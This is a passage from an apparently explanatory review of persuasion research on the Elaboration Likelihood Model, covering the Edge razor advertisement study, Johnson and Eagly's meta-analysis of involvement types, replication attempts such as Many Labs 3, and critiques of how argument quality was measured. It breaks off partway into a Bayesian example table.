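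For the next study, *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann wanted a cue that could not also serve as evidence. They chose the endorser's fame and advertised an invented disposable razor called Edge. In preliminary testing, most people had considered an endorser's fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor, although they liked the famous endorsers more.

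The researchers gave 160 University of Missouri students a booklet of twelve advertisements, ten of them real, with the Edge advertisement sixth. The high-involvement groups read that they could choose a brand of disposable razor as a free gift, and that Edge would soon be on sale in medium-sized Midwestern cities, including their own. The low-involvement groups read that they could choose a brand of toothpaste instead, and that the company was testing Edge only on the East Coast.

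The strong version of the advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor in direct tests and that its handle was ribbed to prevent slipping. The weak version said that the razor came in various colors, floated with minimal rust, and gave no more nicks than its competition. Both versions made five claims, so the number of arguments could not explain any difference in their effects. The advertisement pictured either two well-known athletes, a golfer and a tennis player, or two middle-aged people whom the headline linked to Bakersfield, California.

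Students rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4, which the researchers averaged:

| Involvement | Endorsers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Athletes | 1.80 | −1.36 |
| High | Bakersfield citizens | 1.98 | −1.10 |
| Low | Athletes | 1.85 | 1.21 |
| Low | Bakersfield citizens | 0.96 | −0.12 |

Among students who expected to choose a razor, strong arguments raised the rating by about 3.1 points over weak ones, and the athletes made no significant difference. Among the other students, strong arguments added about 0.9 points and the athletes about 1.1. Involvement interacted significantly with both argument quality and endorser. The interaction with argument quality had an F of 18.5, about three times the value in the exam experiment, which had a similar number of students.

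In this study, the arguments had a significant effect even when involvement was low. Argument quality and athlete endorsement affected the uninvolved students by about the same amount, as the ELM predicts for people in the middle of its continuum. These students rated the razor higher when athletes endorsed it with silly claims (1.21) than when strangers endorsed it with good ones (0.96), though a difference this small could easily be chance.

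The athletes' endorsement didn't change the involved students' opinion of the razor, and a reviewer suggested that these students might have been too busy with the arguments to notice the endorsers. Petty and colleagues replied that the students had read at their own pace, and that involved students recognized and liked the athletes at least as much as the others did.

The researchers had no good direct measure of how much students thought about the razor. Students asked to list their thoughts gave about one each, and the lists didn't vary with involvement. The researchers suspected they had asked too late, after all twelve advertisements. Students also remembered fewer than two of the five claims on average, whichever version they had seen. As in the exam experiment, the main evidence that involved students thought harder is that argument quality affected them more.

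The athletes made uninvolved students like the razor more, but had no significant effect on whether students said they would buy it. Strong arguments did make students more likely to say they would buy Edge the next time they needed a razor. Their average rating on a four-point scale was 2.23, compared with 1.68 for students who had seen weak arguments, and the difference was larger among involved students. Attitudes and intentions correlated more closely among involved students (0.59) than among uninvolved ones (0.36), although this difference fell just short of significance.

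This fits the ELM's prediction that attitudes formed by weighing arguments guide behavior better. But nobody in the study bought a razor, and the uninvolved students had just read that Edge would not be on sale near them. They may have liked the razor but seen little point in saying they would buy it.

### What more claims can prove

Finding that messages with more claims are more persuasive does not show that people weighed the claims. To find out, researchers have to compare the effect of adding strong claims with the effect of adding weak ones, as Petty and Cacioppo did in 1984. The same comparison would help in research on AI messages, which has examined information density, the number of checkable factual claims an AI system puts in a message or conversation.

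## Do personal consequences and personal values affect persuasion in the same way?

By the late 1980s, research on involvement had produced conflicting results. In the exam and razor experiments, involved people were easier to persuade if the arguments were good, whereas in studies by Carolyn Sherif and her colleagues, involved people changed their minds less. Johnson and Eagly thought that the word "involvement" covered several different things, and they tested this with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many separate studies.

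### Consequences, values and impressions

Johnson and Eagly define involvement as a motivation that arises when an issue connects with part of a person's self-concept, and they distinguish three types according to the part involved. Suppose again that a town plans to close its main shopping street to cars on Saturdays. A shopkeeper who might lose customers has outcome-relevant involvement, because the plan affects results she wants. A man who has campaigned against cars for twenty years has value-relevant involvement, because the plan touches his long-held values, and he might feel as strongly about a street in another country. A newcomer who expects to discuss the plan at a dinner party has impression-relevant involvement if she mainly cares what the other guests will think of her.

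Experimenters could produce outcome-relevant involvement with a line or two in a cover story, as in the exam and razor experiments. Value-relevant involvement is harder to create in an hour, so researchers mostly looked for people who already had it. In ten of the fifteen value-relevant studies, they sorted people by their own answers, such as how many positions on an issue they rejected or how important they said it was. Three studies gave people different issues, and one of these compared which careers suit men and women with the postwar status of Paul von Hindenburg. The other two used other methods, such as pointing out a link between a person's attitude and values that were either central or peripheral to them.

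The two types of involvement differ in how long people have had them. *The involvement concept—replaceable or irreplaceable?*, a conceptual analysis from media psychology, traces the Sherifs' version to preconceptions that people form over a lifetime and connect closely with their self-image. A Missouri student, by contrast, had had a stake in next year's exam for only a few minutes.

Philip Zimbardo introduced the impression-relevant type in 1960 under the name "response involvement". His experimenter told some students that their position on an issue would reveal a great deal about them, and others that it would reveal nothing. The students then saw where a friend had marked a scale but were given no arguments, so Johnson and Eagly left this experiment out of their analysis. Later researchers combined similar instructions with full messages. Chaiken did so in her first experiment but produced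 outcome-relevant involvement in her second, so "involvement" meant different things in the two experiments.

People who expect an audience may read a message carefully so that they can discuss it sensibly. But if they don't know what the audience thinks, a moderate opinion is the safest. Johnson and Eagly therefore expected them to avoid fully accepting strong arguments or rejecting weak ones outright.

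### What happened when researchers combined the studies

Johnson and Eagly found 38 usable studies. They excluded studies whose messages gave no arguments, and studies in which involved and uninvolved people had plainly started with different opinions, which ruled out the Sherifs' early work. Two studies each varied two types of involvement, so there were 40 comparisons. Johnson and Eagly asked 182 undergraduates to disregard their own opinions and rate the arguments on a single scale from 1 (very weak) to 15 (very strong).

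The effect size for each comparison, d, is the average persuasion among highly involved people minus the average among less involved people, divided by the standard deviation. A negative d means that involvement made people harder to persuade.

| Type of involvement | Comparisons | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-relevant | 15 | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
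| Outcome-relevant | 20 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.26 |
| Impression-relevant | 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The last two columns cover only messages whose arguments Johnson and Eagly could classify as strong or weak, so their average does not exactly match the column before them.

For outcome-relevant involvement, the overall effect of 0.02 is close to zero because two opposite effects cancel out. As in the 1979 exam experiment, students with a stake agreed more with strong arguments and less with weak ones. Subtracting the weak-argument d from the strong-argument d shows that having a stake widened the gap in agreement between strong and weak arguments by roughly 0.57 standard deviations.

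Value-relevant involvement made people harder to persuade whether the arguments were strong or weak. The 95 percent confidence interval for strong arguments ran from −0.42 to −0.14, so this resistance is unlikely to be due to chance. Bad messages in the older studies are also an unlikely explanation, because even the value-relevant messages that Johnson and Eagly classed as weak averaged 7.9 on the 15-point scale, close to the middle, compared with 6.9 for the weak messages in outcome-relevant studies.

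The size of the resistance is less certain than its direction. Results varied across the value-relevant studies more than chance would explain, and removing the three most discrepant studies shrank the average effect from −0.48 to −0.32. Two of those three gave the involved and uninvolved groups different issues, so the groups may also have differed in what they knew.

People whose values were at stake still resisted less when the arguments were stronger. Johnson and Eagly were surprised to find that argument strength explained more of the variation among the value-relevant studies than among the outcome-relevant ones. After controlling for argument strength, they also found that longer messages were associated with more resistance. Someone determined to disagree may find more to object to in a longer message.

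The impression-relevant figures come from only five studies, and the confidence interval for all messages only just excludes zero, with an upper end of −0.01. The result depends more on the lack of any difference between strong and weak arguments than on the average. Leippe and Elkin (1987) varied both outcome-relevant and impression-relevant involvement in one experiment and found the different effects that Johnson and Eagly describe, but Neises (1988) did the same and found a less distinct difference. Neises also told some participants that the discussion they expected would not take place, and their resistance disappeared. The participants who resisted may have been adjusting the opinion they reported to suit an audience, with little change in what they thought.

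### Who ran the experiment made a difference

Johnson and Eagly noticed that in the outcome-relevant results, Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues obtained the predicted pattern, while most other researchers obtained a weaker one or none. The exception was Leippe and Elkin, whose effects were much larger than usual. Leippe, like Petty and Cacioppo, had earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s, so Johnson and Eagly grouped these studies as the work of "Ohio State researchers" and compared them with the rest.

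| Effect of outcome-relevant involvement (d) | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 |

By the same subtraction, a personal stake widened the gap between strong and weak arguments by about 1.14 standard deviations in the Ohio State studies and by 0.13 in studies by other researchers. Neither of the other researchers' averages differed reliably from zero, but their interval for strong arguments ran from −0.02 to 0.29, so a modest effect there remains possible.

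Johnson and Eagly formed the groups after seeing the results, which can exaggerate the difference between them. But the difference is large, and it hardly changed when they moved Leippe and Elkin's work to the other group or left it out.

Johnson and Eagly could not explain this difference. Their student raters saw as much difference between strong and weak arguments in the Ohio State messages as in the other researchers' messages, and the other researchers had not chosen noticeably more familiar issues. The Ohio State team may have been better at making students feel that they had a stake, but Johnson and Eagly could not test this because 40 percent of the studies had no suitable check on involvement. They also suggested that the Ohio State researchers might have avoided publishing weaker findings, while people less committed to the theory were willing to report theirs. If that happened,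 the true effects are closer to zero than 0.31 and −0.26.

The weak-argument results were also inconsistent across the whole set. Johnson and Eagly had to drop four of the 17 weak-argument comparisons to make the rest agree with each other, which brought the average to −0.21. For strong arguments, they had to drop only one study, by Liberman (1988), which raised the average to 0.41. Its topic was whether essay exams were better than multiple-choice ones, and students may have trusted their own experience of exams over any argument.

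Each of the four had an unusual feature. Leippe and Elkin attributed their message to a student, and careful readers may have found him easy to dismiss once they saw that his arguments were poor. Fredericks (1988), who found the reverse of the prediction, projected the message onto a movie screen and filmed participants as they read it. The razor experiment included people who probably had no use for a disposable razor, and the 1984 experiment on the number of arguments gave some students nine weak ones.

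Johnson and Eagly suggest why weak arguments might make little difference to involved people. A strong case gives careful readers grounds for a new opinion, but a weak case shows only that one speaker argued badly. Readers may therefore reserve judgment until they have better information, and end up about where inattentive readers would. So the claim that a personal stake makes strong arguments more persuasive is better supported than the claim that it makes weak arguments less persuasive.

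### What the meta-analysis leaves out

Johnson and Eagly tested only the part of the classic claim about involvement that concerns arguments. Many of the studies also varied the speaker's credibility or some other feature, but too few varied the same feature to estimate its effect separately, so Johnson and Eagly averaged over these features. Their results therefore provide no evidence on whether people with little at stake rely more than others on experts or on long lists of reasons.

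The figures also don't show how much arguments matter to uninvolved people, because they compare high with low involvement for each kind of argument. Petty and Cacioppo considered the comparison between strong and weak arguments at each level of involvement more important for the ELM. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge this and say they would have included that comparison if they had meant to test the ELM. A d of 0.31 is equally consistent with uninvolved people ignoring the arguments entirely and with their weighing them fairly well but less thoroughly than involved people.

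The analysis used only opinions that people reported on questionnaires soon after the message. It left out delayed measures, such as Chaiken's telephone calls ten days after her first experiment, so Johnson and Eagly could not test the prediction that attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer.

The range of topics was narrow too. Sixteen of the 20 outcome-relevant studies used college issues, and eleven of those used a comprehensive exam. Three used product advertisements, and one used a social policy. Johnson and Eagly's findings about personal consequences therefore come largely from American students who were told they might have to take an exam.

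### One process or several?

The two sides disagreed mainly about how to explain the findings. People whose values were at stake had resisted messages that opposed their views, and students given a new personal stake had, on average, become more responsive to good arguments. Petty and Cacioppo replied in *Involvement and Persuasion: Tradition Versus Integration* (1990) that a single process could explain both findings.

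The ELM could already explain the difference between the two sets of studies, as Johnson and Eagly had acknowledged in a footnote. If any kind of involvement makes people think harder, students who know little about comprehensive exams and have no firm opinion can do little except follow the arguments. People who have argued about abortion for years already have objections, and thinking harder brings more of them to mind. The ELM calls this biased elaboration. On this account, the results differ because of what people already knew and believed, and the type of involvement need not matter.

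This explanation is possible because the two groups of studies also differed in topic and in how much participants knew. Nine of the 15 value-relevant studies used issues that participants knew a good deal about, but none of the 20 outcome-relevant studies did. In 15 of those 20, participants knew little or nothing about the issue. Thirteen of the value-relevant studies used social policy issues, while 16 of the outcome-relevant studies used college issues. Johnson and Eagly acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of the type of involvement from the effects of knowledge and topic.

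The results for strong and weak arguments also give the single-process account some support. Value-relevant involvement reduced persuasion by 0.58 with weak arguments and by 0.28 with strong ones, so involved people may have distinguished between them more sharply than uninvolved people did. That would fit careful but biased thinking better than a refusal to listen. But this comparison is between different studies on different issues, so the pattern may have other causes.

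Johnson and Eagly's reply, *Involvement and Persuasion: Types, Traditions, and the Evidence* (1990), kept the three types of involvement. They had made much of the case for this the year before. They said that merging the types would mean accepting untested assumptions about people's thinking. They also doubted that one hidden difference, such as knowledge, could explain the value-relevant results, because researchers had varied value-relevant involvement in so many ways that a critic would need a separate explanation for each.

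This is a good reply to the suggestion that an incidental feature of the study design produced the resistance. It is less convincing on whether knowledge produced it, because people whose values are at stake may also know more about the issue, whichever method a researcher uses. Johnson and Eagly themselves note that people's values are usually at stake only on issues they know something about.

The way arguments were rated raises a further difficulty for both sides. Johnson and Eagly's raters set their own opinions aside, which a committed opponent would not do. A message the raters thought strong may have drawn mostly unfavorable thoughts from people whose values were at stake, and the ELM would count it as weak for those people. The theory then predicts their resistance, but only through the kind of circular reasoning O'Keefe complained about. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure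 the thoughts of involved and uninvolved people separately, and most of the older studies had not collected thoughts at all.

The types of involvement can also be hard to tell apart. Rhine and Severance (1970) gave students at a University of California campus a message about raising their tuition fees. Johnson and Eagly classed the issue as value-relevant because students had marched on the State Capitol over it and the governor and the press were debating it, though they admitted the case was not clear-cut. The issue also looks like one of personal consequences, and students who marched may have been defending a principle, their own finances, or both.

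### What people already know

If knowledge explains the difference between the two sets of studies, a personal stake should no longer make people more sensitive to argument strength once they know enough about the topic. Johnson tested this in two experiments for his doctoral dissertation at Purdue, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, varying outcome-relevant involvement and the strength of the arguments. In both, strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones among students with more at stake, as in the classic experiments.

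But in the first experiment, this pattern appeared only among people who said they knew little about the topic. Because such people might differ from others in many other ways, Johnson varied knowledge himself in the second experiment, and the pattern again appeared only among people who knew little. He concluded that outcome-relevant involvement may matter only when attitudes are especially vulnerable to influence, and not when they are firmly established.

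This result doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the ELM, in which knowledge makes people better able to judge arguments. More knowledgeable people should then have been better at telling strong arguments from weak ones once they had a reason to try. The theory can still explain the result, because knowledge also gives people objections that can bias their thinking. But since the theory allows for both effects, a researcher needs to say in advance which will be larger.

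The result partly supports each side of the 1990 dispute. Involvement was of the same type throughout, so the limit must have come from knowledge, as Petty and Cacioppo's account would suggest. But in Johnson's experiments, knowledge only removed the usual effect of a personal stake. To explain the value-relevant studies, knowledge would have to make involved people less open than uninvolved people, even to strong arguments.

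A limit of this kind would also change what the classic experiments are about. Johnson and Eagly suggested in 1989 that the outcome-relevant findings may apply essentially to situations "in which attitudes are formed rather than changed". They had in mind what the political scientist Philip Converse called nonattitudes, the answers people give on issues they had hardly any opinion about beforehand. Students in the exam experiments may have been in roughly this position, and those who were moved by the arguments were perhaps forming an opinion for the first time.

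### Can people tell the three types apart?

The meta-analysis sorted studies by what the experimenters had done. Cho and Boster (2005), in *Development and Validation of Value-, Outcome-, and Impression-Relevant Involvement Scales*, tested whether people's own reports of involvement separate into the same three types. They gave 283 students at a New England college a questionnaire about abortion, the death penalty, marijuana, jeans and toothpaste, with each item rated from 1 to 7. Some items were about effects on the student's life, some about the values behind the student's position, and some about what other people would think.

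The answers fitted a model with three separate factors, but how separate they were depended on the topic. The correlation between value and outcome scores was 0.29 for abortion, 0.32 for marijuana and 0.42 for the death penalty, but 0.69 for jeans and 0.79 for toothpaste. People seem to distinguish between a law that affects them and a law that offends their principles. Few people connect toothpaste with their values, and the average student scored about 2 out of 7 on the value items for it.

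An issue can involve people through both their values and its consequences for them, even when the correlation between the two is low. On abortion, students' average ratings were about 4.6 for values and 4.8 for consequences, both above the middle of the scale, so many of them presumably cared for both reasons. An experimenter who uses such an issue cannot assume that it raises only value-relevant involvement.

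The scales did not always relate to other measures as the theory suggested. As Cho and Boster expected, outcome-relevant involvement was the most consistent predictor of how much students looked for information about a topic. They also expected value-relevant involvement to go with more extreme attitudes, and it did on the three social issues. But on abortion and marijuana, outcome-relevant involvement was more strongly related to extremity (0.44 versus 0.32 for abortion, and 0.51 versus 0.34 for marijuana).

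Cho and Boster gave the students no persuasive message, so their results support the idea that people care about issues for different reasons, but do not show whether those reasons change how people respond to arguments. Their scales could help researchers answer this by checking which type of involvement an experiment has produced. Cho and Boster cite one study in which the researchers believed they had controlled outcome-relevant involvement, but had told participants to expect an interview with an expert, which would more likely make participants worry about the impression they gave.

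An experiment to settle Petty and Cacioppo's dispute with Johnson and Eagly would have to use one issue for everyone, vary how much people know about it, and lead some of them to see its consequences for their lives and others to see its connection with their values. If the two groups responded alike at each level of knowledge, a single process would be enough to explain both types of involvement. If people thinking of their values resisted strong arguments even when they knew little, the two types would differ in a way that knowledge cannot explain.

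## How well have the findings survived replication and criticism?

Nobody seems to have repeated Petty and Cacioppo's 1979 or 1981 exam experiments exactly, using a large sample and an analysis fixed in advance. A repetition would be useful because the 1989 meta-analysis found clear effects of a personal stake in studies by Ohio State researchers and very weak effects in studies by others. Large teams have repeated a related experiment on people who enjoy thinking, and Dutch researchers have run small new versions of the involvement experiment.

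### Do people who like thinking respond more to good arguments?

If the ELM is right, people with a high need for cognition, meaning they like to think, should distinguish strong arguments from weak ones more sharply, as people with a stake in the issue do. In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris tested this on just over a hundred students who had scored in the top or bottom third on a need for cognition questionnaire. The students read strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their own university and rated how good and persuasive the arguments were. Strong arguments got higher ratings overall, and the gap between strong and weak arguments was wider among the students who liked to think.

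Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated this experiment with students at 20 colleges and universities in the United States and Canada. They mainly wanted to find out whether the results of psychology experiments change between the start and end of a semester, and the exam arguments were one of ten tests. Their account of the test carries the title of the 1979 article on issue involvement, but the experiment used the 1983 design. All 2,365 students in the analysis read about an exam at their own institution, so the experiment did not vary involvement.

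The table gives the share of the variation in students' ratings that each effect explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Effect | 1983 experiment | Many Labs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong versus weak arguments | 59% (47 to 67) | 3.3% (2.0 to 4.8) |
| Larger gap among people who like thinking | 17% (6 to 29) | under 0.01% (0 to 0.2) |

Students in Many Labs 3 still rated strong arguments above weak ones. But the gap was no larger among students who liked thinking than among the others, and the confidence interval allows for at most a tiny difference between the two groups.

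The team's short questionnaire measured need for cognition less consistently than the original 34 questions (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect). That difference alone would have reduced the original 17 percent to about 13 percent, which a study of this size would almost certainly have detected. The result also held when Ebersole and colleagues analyzed only the top and bottom thirds, as in 1983.

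The drop in the effect of argument quality, from 59 percent to 3.3 percent, may matter more. If students barely distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, there was little difference for a liking for thinking to increase. The team checked this by comparing sites and found that the interaction was, if anything, smaller where argument quality mattered more. But this check is weak because it compared just 20 sites, averaging about 135 students each.

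The format of the session may explain the small effect. Students completed ten tasks in about half an hour, mostly in random order, and some may have skimmed the arguments regardless of how much they liked thinking. Alternatively, an exam at their own institution may have made even students who disliked thinking pay attention. That would shrink the difference between students who liked thinking and those who didn't, but it would not explain why argument quality had so little effect overall.

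### A revised procedure and a nine-site test

Petty had advised the Many Labs 3 team on the design. He and Cacioppo then published a commentary listing possible limitations of the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these by comparing a revised procedure with the Many Labs 3 one. They found the interaction only with the revised procedure.

*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated this work at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, argument quality again had more effect on people who liked thinking. The effect size, f², was 0.025, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.056. Because f² is the variation an effect explains divided by the variation left over, the interaction explained about 2.4 percent of the two combined, roughly a seventh of the 1983 figure. Luttrell and colleagues' estimate was above the interval.

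The nine-site test did not confirm that the revised procedure works better than the old one. The difference between them was in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about 13 times in 100. But the two large studies are hard to reconcile if the procedure makes no difference. The interval from Many Labs 3 allows for an interaction explaining at most 0.2 percent of the variation, while the lower limit of the nine-site interval is about 0.6 percent. Perhaps the procedure mattered and the nine-site comparison was too small to show it, or perhaps the students and sessions differed between the studies in some other way. Ebersole and colleagues recommend using the revised procedure, with large samples, in future work.

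The effects in the classic involvement experiments were also fairly small, which makes these results less discouraging. Dividing an interaction's F by the number of people minus the number of groups gives f² for those experiments too. In the 1981 exam experiment, the interaction between the starting date and argument quality had an f² of about 0.044, which is within the nine-site interval. The razor experiment's was larger, at about 0.12. The true values may be lower, because effect estimates from small published experiments tend to be too large. A small study usually needs a large estimate to reach significance. Detecting an f² of 0.025 reliably would take over 300 people, about twice as many as the exam experiment had.

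Meta-analyses such as Carpenter's (2015), which pools tests of the ELM's predictions about argument quality and processing, cannot remove publication bias by themselves. If researchers mostly published the tests that worked, the average of those tests will be too high.

Need for cognition is also an imperfect substitute for involvement. Experimenters can randomly assign people to expect an exam, but they can't randomly assign how much people enjoy thinking, and those who enjoy it may also have read more or follow arguments more quickly. The mixed results weaken the general claim that motivation to think makes argument quality matter more, but they don't show that giving people a personal stake has no such effect.

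Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, argue that replications add little to theory when their results have several possible explanations, especially if a measure may work differently in the new setting. Many Labs 3 is open to this objection, since its students may have been rushed and its questionnaire was less reliable. But the same standard applies to the original study, which tested about a hundred people at one university and could not randomly assign how much they liked thinking.

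FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Many Labs 3 as a replication of the 1983 experiment and classes its outcome as mixed. The entry omits the nine-site test, which repeated Luttrell and colleagues' version. Such lists may therefore miss other replications, including some of involvement experiments.

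### Is the prediction true by definition?

O'Keefe's complaint that the theory is circular applies to one part of it, the prediction that strong arguments persuade people who think carefully. He compared this finding to the discovery that bachelors are unmarried.

But the pretest does not determine how people with little at stake will respond to the arguments. They might weigh them as carefully as people with more at stake, or a stake might make people so hostile to a proposal that they reject good and bad arguments alike. The prediction that a stake widens the gap in persuasiveness between good and bad arguments can therefore fail, as the prediction about need for cognition did in Many Labs 3.

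Petty and Cacioppo's response partly supports O'Keefe, because they looked for the fault in the procedure. But Luttrell and colleagues then ran a new test of the suspected faults, and the results could have gone against them. The circularity would be worse if they had only relabeled the arguments.

Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, also objects that ELM researchers have generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool, relying on pretests or their own interpretations to tell strong arguments from weak ones. This is reasonable if the aim is only to measure how much people think, just as a teacher can use an easy and a hard question without a theory of difficulty. It is less satisfactory as support for the conclusion that involved people judge a proposal on its merits.

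### How likely and how desirable

An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will have some result and assumes that the result is good. "Graduates of universities with the exam earn more" can fail because the exam may not be what raises salaries, or because the reader may not care about salaries. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated these two components and called them argument strength and argument valence. The names "likelihood" and "desirability" are harder to confuse with strong and weak messages.

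Areni and Lutz asked people to judge how likely and how desirable the results described in Petty and Cacioppo's arguments seemed. The strong and weak arguments differed in desirability but not in likelihood, so Areni and Lutz concluded that the classic experiments had varied only desirability.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’*, a later analysis, partly contradicts this. Two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, examined eighteen arguments for the exam, nine strong and nine weak. For each argument they answered critical questions, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. They classed each answer as counting for or against the argument, and the table gives each class as a share of all answers.

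| Judges' answers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| In favor, on likelihood | 55% | 35% |
| Against, on likelihood | 3% | 15% |
| In favor, on desirability | 35% | 36% |
| Against, on desirability | 0% | 11% |

In some of the weak arguments, the exam led to results that students would hardly want, such as more anxiety, while in the strong ones it led to higher grades and starting salaries. The weak arguments also had poorer evidence that the exam would cause the results. Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently overlooked this difference in evidence.

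Even the strong arguments had gaps. According to one, grades at Duke University had risen by 31 percent after it introduced the exam, compared with 8 percent at similar universities without one. The judges accepted the figures but noted that the rise could have explanations other than harder work and better teaching, such as students no longer spending time on irrelevant subjects.

The classic experiments support a modest claim about the merits of arguments, since the arguments that readers preferred were also better by an independent standard. But readers may have preferred them mainly because the outcomes they described were more appealing.

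### Involvement experiments in the Netherlands

To separate the two components, the Dutch researchers gave 60 students at the University of Nijmegen an argument for an oral final exam. Some read that Nijmegen would introduce the exam the following year, and others that the University of Leiden would introduce it in about ten years. In every version, the promised benefits were higher grades, better teachers and higher starting salaries.

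The strong and weak versions differed only in their evidence. In the strong version, grades had risen by 34 percent at a university with the exam. The weak version added that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, an obvious alternative explanation for the rise. On the improvement in teachers, the strong version cited the Ministry of Education and the weak one cited a teacher. On salaries, the weak version relied on a single hotel and catering school.

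The better evidence did not change students' attitudes, whether or not they expected the exam. Only two of the 302 favorable or unfavorable thoughts that students listed mentioned the planted weaknesses. Students who expected the exam had fewer favorable thoughts, perhaps because they would have to sit it.

With 15 students in each group, the experiment could probably have detected a gap as large as the one between strong and weak arguments among students facing the exam in 1981, but would probably have missed one half that size. The involvement manipulation was also weak, since it passed the 5 percent threshold only in a one-sided test. The two thoughts out of 302 are better evidence, because they suggest that hardly anyone noticed flaws the researchers had made fairly obvious.

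Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, went further by varying involvement, desirability and likelihood separately. Arguments for more desirable outcomes were more persuasive, but stronger evidence that the outcomes would follow did not increase persuasion. Involvement did not interact with either component. This lack of interaction is harder to dismiss because desirability did affect attitudes, so argument quality had an effect that involvement could have enlarged.

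These findings suggest another explanation for the classic results. Students may notice attractive outcomes easily but rarely check whether a policy would produce them. If so, students who expect to take the exam next year might respond more to a promise of higher salaries because they would be the ones earning them, even if they think no harder about the argument.

This account cannot explain all the evidence. In the 1976 study, distraction shrank the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments without changing anyone's stake. The ELM's supporters could also say that how much a person wants an outcome is part of an argument's merits for that person, since Petty and Cacioppo define an argument by its relevance to the individual. Even so, weighing how much one wants an outcome takes much less thought than reworking a tax return before making up one's mind, as Petty and Cacioppo's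 citizen does.

Readers' circumstances and opinions also affect what they consider a good argument. In a 2026 experiment with 395 students, those with high personal involvement rated arguments as stronger, and arguments that appealed to positive emotions scored higher than neutral or negative ones. The experiment varied emotional appeal, so it does not show whether involvement lowers ratings of bad arguments, as the classic pattern would suggest.

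Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports three experiments in which people's beliefs about a political topic affected their evaluations of arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. A pretest on undecided students may therefore misclassify arguments for people who already have an opinion. This is less of a problem for topics on which few people have an opinion, which may be one reason researchers kept using the comprehensive exam as a topic.

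### Must uninvolved people choose between arguments and cues?

Stiff (1985), in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, criticized the ELM on different grounds. He interpreted Petty and Cacioppo's 1981 presentation of the theory to mean that people must process either the message or the surrounding cues. He asked why highly involved people could not make more effort and use both, and why people who wanted to save effort would process anything at all. He also argued that the 1981 exam experiment showed that involved students processed more of the message, but did not show that uninvolved students processed more information about the source.

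Stiff preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which mental capacity expands when a task demands more. As involvement rises, people can take in more about both the message and the source. At some point the message takes up so much attention that the source loses influence.

Stiff's meta-analysis found that the effect of supporting evidence on attitudes grew steadily with involvement, while the effect of the source's credibility grew at first and then declined. The results did not support his predictions about how knowledge would change these effects. Because he compared different studies, their topics and audiences may have varied along with involvement.

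Stiff's theory therefore predicts that neither arguments nor sources will have much effect on people with little at stake, and that sources will have the most influence at moderate involvement. The ELM predicts that sources matter most, relative to arguments, when involvement is low. The exam experiment can't show which prediction is right because it had only two levels of involvement, and a rise followed by a fall can look like a straight decline when measured at only two points. The students who expected the exam in ten years may also have been moderately involved by everyday standards, since they had a recording to rate.

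Stiff's criticism applies less to the 1986 version of the ELM, which allows arguments and cues to work together, as they did in the razor experiment. But that version does not predict a peak at moderate involvement, so Stiff's result would still be a problem if an experiment with several levels of involvement confirmed it.

### Is a trusted source just another piece of evidence?

Kruglanski and Thompson proposed in 1999 that there is only one route to persuasion, in which people treat both cues and arguments as evidence for a conclusion. "An education commission recommends the exam, and such commissions are usually right" has the same form as "grades rose where universities introduced the exam". In both cases, people draw a conclusion from a fact and something they already believe about what such facts mean.

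On this view, the classic experiments confounded the type of evidence with its length and difficulty. In the exam experiment, students needed only a moment to learn whether the report came from a national commission or a high-school class, but they had to listen to eight arguments on a tape. Students with little at stake may have relied on the source because it was the shortest and easiest evidence.

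This theory instead predicts that people with little at stake will respond to a brief, plain argument as readily as to a brief description of an expert. It also predicts that they will neglect a source's expertise if they can only work it out from a long account of a career, whereas people with more at stake will take it into account. A clean test would vary the type of evidence and its length independently, so that some people get a long biography and a one-line argument.

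The Dutch results fit this theory fairly well. Anyone can see at once that a higher salary is desirable, so involvement should make little difference to how people respond to it. Checking whether the exam raises salaries takes more work, and most students apparently didn't do it even when they expected to sit the exam.

The ELM already accepts that a source can serve as an argument and that a list of arguments can serve as a cue. Its defenders can reply that what matters is whether a person makes a quick inference from information or scrutinizes it carefully. If those differ only in degree, the two theories are quite close. They differ more on cues such as pleasant music, which is not obviously evidence for anything.

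### When following an expert is rational

Bayesian theories of argument go further and address how much a source or an argument should change a rational person's belief. They represent belief as a probability and update it with Bayes' theorem. In the theorem's odds form, a person's odds for a claim after hearing something equal their odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely they would be to hear it if the claim were true than if it were false.

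Suppose a resident thinks there is a 50 percent chance that closing the main street to cars would help local shops. She then hears about a successful trial elsewhere. If closures help, there is an 80 percent chance that a reliable speaker could report such a trial, and if they don't, a 20 percent chance. Her odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and her belief rises to 80 percent. For a weak argument, those chances might be 60 and 40 percent, which would raise her belief to 60 percent.

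Now suppose the speaker has only a 50% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable speaker is equally likely to make either argument, whatever the truth.

| Speaker | Belief after strong argument | Belief after weak argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
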